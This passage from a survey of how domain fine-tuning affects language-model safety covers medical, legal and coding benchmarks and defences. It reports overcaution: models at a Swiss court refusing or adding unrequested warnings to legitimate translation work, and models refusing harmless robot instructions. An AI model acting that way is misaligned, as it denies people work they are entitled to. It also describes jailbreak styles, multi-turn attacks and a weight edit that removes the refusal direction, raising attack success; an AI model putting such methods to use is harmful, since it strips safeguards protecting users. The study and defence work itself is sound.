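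SPECTRA's results partly address the objection. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal within one fixed model, but doubt that any such direction is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning. The general model's direction still worked in all five specialist models, which is good evidence that something survives. However, the best layer had changed in four of them, and the strength of the edit needed retuning. The stable exam scores and false-refusal rates suggest that the edit is fairly specific, but a projection that keeps half or more of the dimensions hardly isolates a small region for safety.

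A developer can use SPECTRA even if safety isn't separable, as long as the side effects are small in the model being edited. But without separability, there is no general reason to expect small side effects in the next model, so the developer needs to repeat the calculation and run a full set of tests after each new round of fine-tuning.

### What refusals leave out

The refusal direction comes from requests that a model should plainly decline. The parent with the open bottle of paracetamol and the man hiding savings from a divorce court need fuller replies. Strengthening the refusal direction does not help the model write those replies and could prevent them. SPECTRA's tests would count a flat refusal to the man as a complete success.

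Other kinds of caution seem to depend on partly different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of request, including those that are harmful, lack essential information, exceed the model's abilities or seek professional advice it isn't qualified to give. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

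Admitting uncertainty also seems to be separate from refusing harmful requests. According to *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Aaliyan showed that the two behaviours do not share the same dominant direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found some common structure, but also parts specific to each type of refusal. One part led models to explain a refusal by what they didn't know, and the other led them to cite safety. Restoring the general refusal direction could therefore leave a medical model just as likely as before to guess about a new drug.

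Calculating a direction for each missing behaviour and adding them all looks unpromising, given Joad and colleagues' results. Adding any of their 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. When they steered Gemma-2-9B strongly along the direction for unqualified advice, it refused every request in the test, half of which were harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording, with one producing professional disclaimers and another producing short expressions of confusion.

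Those experiments used constant steering, and a gated edit like SPECTRA's might do better. But to ask when a patient took the last dose, the model must notice what a particular message leaves out and choose a useful question. Training on examples of good answers seems more likely to teach this. A weight edit could serve as a quick repair for refusals that domain training has weakened.

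## Comparisons of released medical models

A hospital is more likely to download a finished medical model than to train its own, so it needs to know how the available models behave. It can test this by sending the same harmful requests to a released medical model and to the general model it came from. This comparison tests the model as users get it, so it reflects all the developer's decisions together but can't show which one made the difference. Medical models differ in their data, training method and starting checkpoint, and it isn't always clear which checkpoint was used.

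Most of these tests start from MedSafetyBench, which Han, Kumar and colleagues released in 2024 and Wu and colleagues later used to test PolicyAlign. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *JMedEthicBench* that its ethical principles are broad and that its requests are all single messages in English. Newer tests use requests that are disguised, are spread over a conversation, or require the model to act instead of advise.

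### Dangerous requests in medical language

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedHarm, a set of 1,100 requests, with 110 in each of ten categories of medical harm, such as overdose, poisoning and the use of drugs against other people. Language models drafted the requests, and then reviewers with medical backgrounds removed the weak ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% of the requests in the set have a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report.

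A judge model labeled an answer unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. It separately labeled whether the answer gave concrete steps someone could follow. On 200 answers that people also labeled, the judge's labels matched theirs 91% of the time for safety and 88% for concrete steps.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Answers with usable harmful steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
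| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B (medical) | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical (medical) | 61.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B (medical) | 22.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

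The researchers reached the last four models through their developers' online services and ran the others themselves.

Medical training can't be the whole reason for UltraMedical's alarming result. The other medical fine-tune, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers only 4.8% of the time. FuseChat, a general-purpose fine-tune of the same Llama model, gave them 4.5% of the time, so in this pair, training on medical data reduced safety about as much as training on ordinary chat data.

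The averages also don't show that unsafe answers are concentrated in particular categories. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the requests in the weapons category, which accounts for roughly 83 of its 96 unsafe answers. About 13 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 18 unsafe answers came from the category on the criminal use of anaesthesia, where UltraMedical failed on 92.7% of requests. A hospital should therefore ask for results by category, because a model with a low average can still give unsafe answers to nearly every request of one kind.

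Surprisingly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, did better than GPT-5.5. One reason may be that the models received only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Strict marking may also have contributed. If GPT-5.5 gives safe completions, as GPT-5 does, the judge may have counted some of them as unsafe.

### The choice of baseline

Meta released Llama-3.1-8B as a base model and as an Instruct model, which has had Meta's chat and safety training. How well Aloe-Beta, a family of medical models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, compares depends on which of the two is the baseline.

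Li and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of MedHarm's requests. Aloe-Beta-8B, which was fine-tuned from that model, gave unsafe answers to 23.9%, a drop of 35.8 percentage points. They identify it as the only model that fine-tuning made safer, but its rate is still 22.3 points higher than the Instruct model's 1.6%.

Both calculations are correct. The first measures how much safety the whole training process added, which is useful to a developer. A hospital deciding what to install needs the second, which measures how much safety it would give up by choosing Aloe over Meta's publicly available general model.

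Aloe's Qwen version, at 22.6%, is only 1.9 points worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two Aloe models are almost equally safe, although the two Instruct models are 19 points apart. The Aloe recipe seems to bring both small models to about the same level of safety, so how large the loss looks depends mostly on how safe the Instruct model used as the baseline is.

The same problem affects the main result for UltraMedical. Li and colleagues list the Instruct model as its starting point, which would mean that medical training destroyed most of its safeguards. But on the download page for *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical*, the developers at Tsinghua C3I Lab say they built it on "Meta's Llama-3.1-8B", which is the base model's name. The metadata in a copy of that page lists the Instruct model instead. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *UltraMedical* that the developers used base models for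 the earlier Llama 3 versions.

If UltraMedical started from the base model, its unsafe rate barely changed, going from 59.7% to 61.2%. Training would then have failed to add safeguards rather than destroyed existing ones. A hospital gets the same unsafe model in either case, but the developer would need a different remedy. Replaying refusals or constraining the first few tokens can protect safeguards a model already has, but a base model still needs to learn them.

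The starting checkpoint may explain much of the variation between medical models on MedHarm. OpenBioLLM-8B and JSL-Med, both listed as built on the Llama 3 base model, gave unsafe answers 61.8% and 62.7% of the time. Med-V1-L3B is an exception. The study lists it as also built on a base model, with three billion parameters, but it gave unsafe answers 11.0% of the time.

### What went into Aloe

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, describe three stages of training. In the first, they fine-tuned the base model on about two million examples, a fifth of them from outside medicine to keep the model from forgetting general skills. In the second, they merged the result with the official Instruct model to combine Aloe's medical knowledge with Instruct's ability to follow instructions. The merging method drops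 the smallest values, scales up the rest to compensate, and combines those whose signs agree.

The last stage was two rounds of preference optimisation. The first used about 252,000 pairs of answers that covered medicine, general preferences and safety. The second used only jailbreaks. Its data included about 16,800 requests that the researchers took from public safety collections and rewrote with jailbreak templates, as well as 61,000 adversarial examples in 20 styles of attack. For the 8B model, the second round took about nine GPU-hours, compared with almost 550 for the medical fine-tuning.

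Li and colleagues attribute Aloe's improvement over the base model to its safety data. That is plausible, but the merge could account for much of the improvement, because it added weights from a model that was unsafe only 1.6% of the time. MedHarm scores for Aloe before and after the merge would separate the two effects, but nobody has published them.

Safety data alone also can't explain why Aloe did better than UltraMedical. Zhang and colleagues added a collection of safety data to the preference data for the Llama 3 versions of UltraMedical. Their reward model, which scores answers during training, picked the safer of two answers 91.2% of the time on a general test. Tsinghua doesn't mention this safety data in its description of the Llama 3.1 version, so that version may have been trained without it.

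Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran their own safety test, with ten kinds of jailbreak and Llama Guard as the judge. They compared each Aloe model with the official Instruct model from the same family.

| Aloe model | Instruct model's attack success (%) | Aloe's attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 17 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 29 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 15 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 14 | 8 |

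The Aloe recipe roughly halved attack success in the two large models and made little difference to the small ones. This is the best evidence among released models that a medical model can be safer than the general chat model it competes with. MedHarm tested only the small versions, so its results may understate the recipe's benefit. However, Aloe's developers both trained and tested it on jailbreaks. The attack styles came from a separate benchmark, but such a test still favors Aloe more than MedHarm's clinical pretexts do.

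On the download page for *Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B*, the developers at HPAI-BSC tell people not to use the model for clinical practice, diagnosis or any kind of health advice.

### Conversations in Japanese

JMedEthicBench tests whether a model stays safe over several messages. Liu and colleagues started with 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association and had five language models write questions that would violate those guidelines. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of five other models refused it. Other models then turned each question into a conversation using one of seven strategies, such as presenting the request as historical research or fiction. The final test has 2,345 three-message conversations, five for each pairing of guideline and strategy. Two judge models rated every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

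The most useful comparison is between the Qwen3 chat models and II-Medical, two medical models that other developers fine-tuned from them. The starting checkpoint is much less of a problem here than with UltraMedical. Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60 and its medical version 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Medical training therefore made both models less safe, and the larger model's score fell further, the opposite of what happened with Aloe. Size can't be the only reason, because II-Medical and Aloe differ in many other ways.

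The judges are reliable enough for this purpose. Human annotators rated 327 answers, and their scores were within two points of the judges' average 76.5% of the time. An error of a point or two would matter much less in an average over about 7,000 answers than in a single answer, unless the judges consistently favoured one model's style.

Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 after the first message to 6.5 after the second and 5.5 after the third. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that conversation gradually weakens a model's safeguards. They may be right, but the scores may also have fallen because the requests became more harmful. In their example, the first message is a harmless academic question and the last openly asks for something dangerous. To separate the two effects, they would also have to send the last message on its own.

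The researchers also tested six medical models in English, to see whether their low scores were due to the use of Japanese. A model passed a conversation if all three of its answers scored above 2. All six models did worse in English. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, passed 34.8% of the conversations in Japanese and 16.1% in English, while MedGemma-4B passed 26.1% and 16.4%. Most of the commercial models passed more than 85% of the Japanese conversations.

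So the weakness isn't limited to Japanese. The study doesn't show whether medical training caused it in MedGemma, because neither version of the test included the Gemma 3 models that MedGemma came from, and those might have scored just as low.

The medical models also tended to do worse than general models of similar size on a Japanese medical licensing exam. II-Medical-8B got 39.0% of the questions right. The test limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning models before they reached a conclusion.

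### Models in charge of a care robot

A medical model may also control equipment. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received a description of the room, a list of 11 things the robot could do, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medicine. The model could refuse or reply with commands in JSON. GPT-5.4 judged whether the response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles.

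On average, the models broke a principle 54.4% of the time. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with public weights. This is a problem for hospitals whose privacy rules prevent them from sending patient data to an outside company, because the models they can run themselves tend to be less safe.

Nakao and Takemoto paired the 14 medical models among the 72 with their general counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and only seven of the 14 were safer than their counterparts. The average difference was small because the changes went in both directions. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Aloe, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than Gemma 3 at four billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. The larger model also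 did better in Aloe's own test.

The result for UltraMedical contradicts MedHarm, where the model was far less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A difference in versions is unlikely to explain this, because both studies tested UltraMedical models built on Llama 3.1, and Nakao and Takemoto found the same improvement in those built on Llama 3.

The studies' different baselines explain more. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unsafe only 1.6% of the time, so further training could barely make it safer but could make it much less safe. In the robot study, all 17 models in the Llama family broke a principle more than 60% of the time, so UltraMedical could be safer than its counterpart and still be very unsafe.

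The Llama models probably did so badly because the task was to fill in a command, and a model that has learned to decline in conversation may not decline there. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier work in which models that reliably refused in ordinary text refused much less often when they had to produce structured output. If Llama's safeguards hardly work in this setting, losing them makes little difference, and the result depends on the medical model's other tendencies.

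One of those habits could be failing to produce valid commands. A model that answers a harmful order with a paragraph of medical prose, or with a command the robot can't carry out, may leave the order undone. The study also tested the models on harmless instructions, but it counted only explicit refusals as failures, so it would have missed this. Testing the same UltraMedical checkpoint both ways, and recording how often it produces valid commands, would show whether it is safer with a robot or only less capable.

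These explanations would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested them. Until someone does, a hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model's safety score in conversation is much of a guide to how it will behave when it can take actions.

### Refusals that help and refusals that don't

Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their harmful instructions as a harmless one to check whether the safer models were refusing everything. They mostly were not. On average, models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and this over-refusal rate had almost no correlation with the violation rate across all 72 models. But among the seven Claude models, the safest family, those with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

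The researchers also tried a runtime prompt on the 17 models that had broken a principle more than 80% of the time. It told them to be responsible and not to generate harmful content, once in the system prompt and again after each instruction. This did little to make up for the safeguards missing from the models' weights, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the prompt, the medical model MedGemma-4B went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, which made it useless as a robot's controller.

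MedHarm tried to measure useful caution directly. A judge scored each answer for "safe helpfulness", which should be high only if the answer leaves out dangerous details and still offers sound guidance, such as where to get help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 and UltraMedical scored 48.1. Adding a filter, Llama Guard, in front of the Llama model almost eliminated unsafe answers, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3 because blocked users received only a standard refusal. The filter also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless medical questions.

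The safe helpfulness score is a good idea, but it may not reward guidance as intended. For all 15 models in the main comparison, it was within ten points of the share of answers that weren't unsafe, and usually within four. If the judge had rewarded guidance, a model that refused curtly should have scored much lower than one that refused and then explained what to do. The judge probably gave nearly full marks to any refusal that a model wrote itself, since it seems unlikely that all these models refuse equally helpfully.

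Two other benchmarks come closer to measuring what a worried parent needs from a medical model. CARES (Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial medical requests and sorts answers into acceptance, caution and refusal, instead of only counting refusals. HealthBench (OpenAI, 2025) grades answers in realistic health conversations against criteria physicians wrote for each conversation. A criterion can require the model to ask how much paracetamol a child has taken, or to send the parent to an emergency department. Running HealthBench on Aloe, UltraMedical and MedGemma alongside their base and Instruct versions would test for caution that a count of refusals misses.

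## Tests of legal and coding models

A legal model can cite court cases that don't exist, refuse work that lawyers have to do, or help someone break the law. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests should reduce how often it helps people break the law, but doesn't address invented cases and can make it refuse legitimate work. Similarly, a coding model that refuses to write malware may still introduce security flaws into ordinary programs.

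### Help with unlawful acts

In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a test from the rules that professionals must follow. It has 2,635 harmful requests, of which 887 concern law, 911 finance and 837 medicine. Each legal request would break at least one of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, such as the rule on conflicts of interest. Three legal experts reviewed every request, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

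In a test of 19 models, strong general models met basic expectations, while specialised models often failed. The test compared different groups of models, so legal training may not be the cause. A small legal model built on a base model could do worse than a large commercial one simply because it never had much safety training. The test also treats refusal as the only correct response. PolicyAlign trained a general model on the same professional rules, which made the model's answers to unsafe legal requests much less harmful.

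Many people who ask a legal model for help with something unlawful are not lawyers. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 5,747 requests based on real court judgments from China and the United States, covering 269 types of offence. A judge model checked whether each answer helped with the offence and whether it gave a responsible warning or guidance. The table shows some of the results.

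| Model | Safe answers, China (%) | Safe answers, US (%) | Warning or guidance, China (%) | Warning or guidance, US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7 | 84.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 66.7 | 82.9 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.7 | 59.2 | 71.5 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 68.1 | 55.9 |
| o3-mini | 60.4 | 71.4 | 19.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 57.2 | 43.0 | 23.6 |
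| Magistral | 14.5 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 17.1 |

Llama was the safest model overall, but mostly because it refused in a single sentence. The man who wants to hide savings from a divorce court would not learn from it what he must disclose. On the Chinese requests, Gemini was almost as safe and usually gave guidance as well, so a model can be safe and still give guidance. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

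The pattern of failures is more likely to last. The models the researchers examined more closely gave more help with non-violent offences than with violent ones, and more help to people who wanted a false excuse for something they had already done. In the Chinese cases, these models were also less safe on offences that carry short sentences, which make up most real prosecutions. A developer who tested a legal model only on murder and terrorism would miss the requests it is most likely to receive.

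GPT-4o's rate of safe answers was also about three to six points lower when the American user was not White. In both countries, users in less prestigious jobs were more likely to get unlawful help. A student model trained on GPT-4o's answers could learn these differences, and a single average score would not show them.

Wang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 on widely used public safety data. Supervised fine-tuning made Llama significantly less safe on both countries' requests and Qwen less safe on the Chinese ones. Preference optimisation did somewhat better, with modest gains for Qwen, but it didn't consistently reduce unlawful help.

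The choice of data may again explain part of this. The researchers combined the safety data with UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferred answers, and the 216-run study had found that training on general conversations can weaken refusals. Llama also began to give warnings and guidance more often, though still in well under 60% of its answers. A model that discusses a request instead of refusing it in one sentence has more chances to say something harmful.

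### Getting the law wrong

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the law that protects people. Its 24,860 multiple-choice questions and 1,106 open ones were drawn from legal materials from mainland China and Hong Kong, on subjects from domestic violence to consumer rights. Twenty general models answered 68.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 80.5%.

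Language models wrote many of the test's questions. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 89.8% were correct, so a lawyer who answered every question correctly might score only about 90%. The test also measures knowledge more than conduct, since a model could correctly state what a divorcing man must disclose and still help him hide it.

The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3%, three points lower than the older Llama-3-8B, and the researchers found many refusals when they read the weaker models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B's safety on requests about crime may therefore come partly from a general reluctance to discuss legal trouble.

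None of these tests checks whether a model invents cases, statutes or quotations. Wang and colleagues come closest, since they recorded whether an answer named the right category of offence, which GPT-4o did for only 14.9% of the American requests. But an answer can name the right category and still cite a fictitious precedent.

Distillation could make fabricated citations more common. A large teacher may confidently cite a real case that it remembers. A small student that has never learned the case can't acquire all the knowledge behind the citation from one example, but it can learn to write confident citations. The student could therefore learn to make up cases even if every case the teacher cited was real. A developer could reduce this risk by giving both models the relevant documents, or by training the student to say when it can't confirm a citation.

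As a simpler precaution, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses its models only for narrow tasks such as tentative translations and short summaries, according to *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The staff know the languages and have the original document, so they can check the result.

### A court whose models refused its work

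Criminal rulings often describe sexual and violent offences in detail. The court's staff found that models sometimes refused to process these passages or added warnings about disturbing content. The warnings distracted staff and could also look like an attempt to influence how they judged the case.

Wuhrmann and colleagues measured the problem in June 2026. They started with more than 15,000 public documents from the court's Criminal Law Division, found 648 passages with sexual, violent or obscene words, and kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 concerned sexual offences or minors and 11 concerned physical violence. A language model translated the German or French originals so that every passage existed in German, French, Italian and English.

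The final test has 5,200 requests to translate or summarise a passage. Five models similar to those at the court answered every request three times, with no system prompt. Three judge models then voted on whether each answer was a refusal or contained an unrequested warning.

| Model | Refused summary (%) | Refused translation (%) | Warning on summary (%) | Warning on translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
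| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemma almost never refused to translate, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. A test that counted only refusals would miss these warnings. The passages were unusually severe, so both rates should be lower in the court's everyday work.

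Refusals and warnings varied widely with the output language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added warnings to 41.2% of translations into English, compared with 20% to 23% for the other languages. Both Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the same language as the passage. An English-only test could therefore lead a Swiss court to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will refuse or add warnings.

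A model's answers to the same request also varied by chance. For 12.9% of the combinations of model and request, some of the three answers contained a refusal or warning and others did not. All three contained one for 6.0% of the combinations, and none did for 81.1%.

Llama sometimes completed a summary but left out crucial details of the offence. One judge model flagged softened or missing details in 12.3% of Llama's summaries, although the judge models often disagreed about this. Such an omission could be worse than a refusal because a clerk is less likely to notice it.

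The researchers tried two remedies on Llama 3.3, the first of which was a runtime prompt. A single sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the court halved its refusals on a sample of 500 requests. A much longer prompt, which explicitly permitted violent and sexual material, mainly reduced warnings and had less effect on refusals. The researchers ran each prompt only once and say a larger test is needed.

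The other remedy was a weight edit that removes the refusal direction, the reverse of what SPECTRA does.

| Measure | Original (%) | Edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on court work | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Warnings on court work | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (XSTest) | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Attack success (HarmBench) | 14.5 | 55.5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |

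The edit solved the court's refusal problem and lowered translation quality by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, but attacks succeeded nearly four times as often. The model also became less truthful. Fewer refusals do not justify that loss in legal work, where a false statement can do more damage than an unnecessary warning. A court can limit the danger of harmful requests by keeping the edited model on its own computers with restricted access, but a company selling the model to the public could not.

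Qwen3 did all the work without refusals or warnings and without any edit, so a court that can choose its model may not need either remedy. But the study didn't measure Qwen3's attack success or compare the quality of its translations with Llama's.

A student that copied Llama 3.3 perfectly would have a loss of zero and still refuse the same rulings, so better distillation would not have helped this court. The problem is the teacher's behaviour, which suits an anonymous member of the public better than a court clerk. A developer should therefore correct the teacher for the job before distilling it. One way would be context distillation with the one-sentence court prompt, adding some plainly harmful requests to the training set so that the student keeps refusing those. Wuhrmann and colleagues did not try this, but it might keep far more of the model's safeguards than the edit did.

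### Legal models and their own bases

Very few studies compare a legal model with the exact model it came from. Wang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and the court study tested only general models. TRIDENT includes specialised models, but its main finding is how they compare with strong general ones. The SPECTRA study made a legal version of Llama 2 safer but gave no results for the original chat model.

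The 216-run study made the right comparison, between models before and after fine-tuning, and legal fine-tuning weakened refusals only slightly. But the study used general harmful requests and did not test whether the models would help a client deceive a court, cite accurately, or summarise a criminal file. A law firm that wants to know how legal training changed its model will have to run these tests itself, on both the legal model and its starting checkpoint.

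### Refusing to write malicious programs

There are more tests of coding models, and several compare the same model before and after training. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 malicious coding requests in 13 categories, such as ransomware and keyloggers. Some are single messages and others spread the request over a conversation, which makes it harder to recognise. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower on conversations than on single messages.

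The researchers tested nine open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared each original chat or coding model with the same model given a safety prompt, and with a version trained on the malicious requests using LoRA. The table shows results for four of the models and the average for all nine.

| Model | Refused: original (%) | With safety prompt (%) | After safety training (%) |
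|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 14.3 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 49.0 | 56.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 15.8 | 16.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8 | 18.3 | 45.8 |
| Average of nine models | 22.3 | 25.9 | 47.6 |

Training added about 25 points on average, while the prompt added less than four. The prompt nearly doubled refusals in the smallest Qwen model shown but made Llama-3.2-3B refuse less. For models of this size, training this safeguard into the weights seems to work much better than putting it in the prompt.

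The training also raised average refusals from about 17% to 40% on requests for a category of malicious software that the researchers had excluded from the training set. However, the trained models still answered more than half of all the malicious requests, and only the 14B model refused most of those in the excluded category.

Ordinary coding ability fell by about one point on average. The coding tests are short, harmless programming problems, so they wouldn't reveal whether a trained model had begun to refuse legitimate security work. For example, a company that hires people to test its own defences needs code that closely resembles an attacker's. This is the coding equivalent of the court's problem, and it needs a separate test.

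### Keeping refusals through harmful fine-tuning

A developer who trains refusals into a model's weights also has to protect them from customers' fine-tuning. Many providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and some customers will submit harmful examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a defence called SafeHold. The provider runs the training, so it can add its own terms to the loss.

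Before training starts, the provider picks eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. It runs the original model on the eight requests and saves its probabilities for the first token of each answer. At every training step it then minimises

L = L_data + 0.6 × KL(pθ || p₀) + 1.0 × L_refusal

L_data is the ordinary loss on the customer's example. The KL term compares the current model's first-token probabilities with those saved from the original model, averaged over the eight requests. L_refusal is small when the current model gives a high probability to every token of the standard refusal. A single update lowers all three.

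Two experiments explain why the researchers used both the KL term and the refusal term. In the first, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful data and examined 32 requests for which the model still gave a refusing opening a probability above 90%. The model went on to produce harmful content in 22 of these cases. Protecting the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues did against harmless fine-tuning, may therefore not be enough when the data are deliberately harmful. In the second experiment, average attack success was 71.9% with the KL term alone, 43.3% with the refusal term alone, and 23.1% with both.

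The next table gives averages over five models, each fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples from outside programming. The attack success figures are for malicious coding requests. LiSA had the lowest attack success of the five earlier defences compared.

| Version | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 4.3 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 95.1 | 59.0 | 38.2 |
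| Fine-tuned with LiSA | 47.4 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| Fine-tuned with SafeHold | 23.1 | 2.7 | 48.4 |

The models ended up safer than they were before the harmful training, which is remarkable if it holds up. Some of the other figures look odd. Models that had just learned to comply with almost every malicious request apparently refused 59% of harmless ones. The original models also scored 14 to 28 points lower on the coding test HumanEval than the same four models did when Zhou and colleagues tested them. Compressed weights or a different prompt format might explain the lower scores. If so, part of SafeHold's apparent gain in coding ability may come from how its models format their answers.

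SafeHold was also sensitive to its settings. With DeepSeek-Coder, attack success averaged 34.8% at the recommended weight on the refusal term, 69.7% at half that weight and 59.2% at double. The researchers used a single random seed in this comparison, and changing only the seed has caused differences that large in other studies. A provider would probably have to tune the method for each model.

In the study, harmful examples from outside programming weakened refusals of malicious coding requests more than harmful coding examples did. A provider therefore can't protect a coding model by screening only the code that customers submit. The result is also a warning for other specialist models.

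### Writing secure code when nobody asks for it

A coding model can refuse every malicious request and still write code for looking up customers that gives an attacker access to the database. The usual coding tests wouldn't catch this flaw.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make security flaws in a model's code more common. For *SoK*, a survey of security in AI-written code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on public comments from news sites. Half the data sets contained harmless comments, half contained toxic ones, and none contained code. The models then wrote solutions to the HumanEval problems, and two programs checked their code for suspicious patterns.

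The rate of flaws rose by 16% after training on harmless comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, while the programs worked at least as well as before. Llama's rate rose by 27.3% on average and Qwen's by 9.5%, perhaps because Qwen's earlier training included much more code. These are relative increases, so a 34% rise could take a model from 5% to 6.7%. HumanEval's small puzzles offer few chances for serious security mistakes, and one of the two checking programs mostly looks for general coding errors.

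Even so, the finding that training on conversation made the code less secure extends the earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made models behave badly in conversation. A company that fine-tunes a coding model on its support tickets or chat logs should check the model's code afterwards for security flaws as well as errors.

The same survey tested whether examples in the prompt influence security. Six models received 200 functions, either with a known flaw or with the flaw corrected. The models didn't reproduce significantly more flaws when given the flawed version, or fewer when given the corrected one. This is reassuring for anyone who gives a model old code, but it also suggests that a few secure examples in a runtime prompt won't make a model write secure programs.

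### Training secure coding step by step

*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) trains a finished coding model to write more secure code. The main obstacle is a shortage of training examples. Programmers fix many flaws before they commit their code, and an earlier project, SafeCoder, found only 465 usable corrections in 145 million commits. Ordinary training tasks don't help much, since only about 0.7% of them lead a model to write a recognised flaw.

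ProSec therefore creates harmless tasks that are likely to result in flawed code. It begins with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. For each flaw and programming language, a general language model lists situations where the flaw tends to occur, then turns them into ordinary programming tasks. For the flaw in the customer lookup, it might produce a task about searching an online shop's orders by name. ProSec then groups similar tasks and keeps one from each group so that the final set is varied.

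The coding model then attempts each task several times, and a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, looks for flaws. Whenever it finds one, the coding model receives its program and a description of the flaw, and has to repair it. The analyser checks the repairs and rejects any that are still insecure. This works because a model can often fix a flaw when told about it, even if it makes the same mistake unprompted.

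Each success gives a flawed and a repaired program for the same task. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the repaired version. The training prompt contains only the task, not the description of the flaw. This is similar to context distillation.

If a model trains only on these pairs, and every preferred program cleans its input in a certain way, the model may start doing so everywhere, including in programs where it causes errors. ProSec therefore adds pairs for ordinary tasks that teach the model to prefer its normal program to the security fix. To choose these pairs, the researchers first train a trial copy of the model on the security pairs alone. They keep the ordinary programs that this training makes less likely as it makes the secure repairs more likely.

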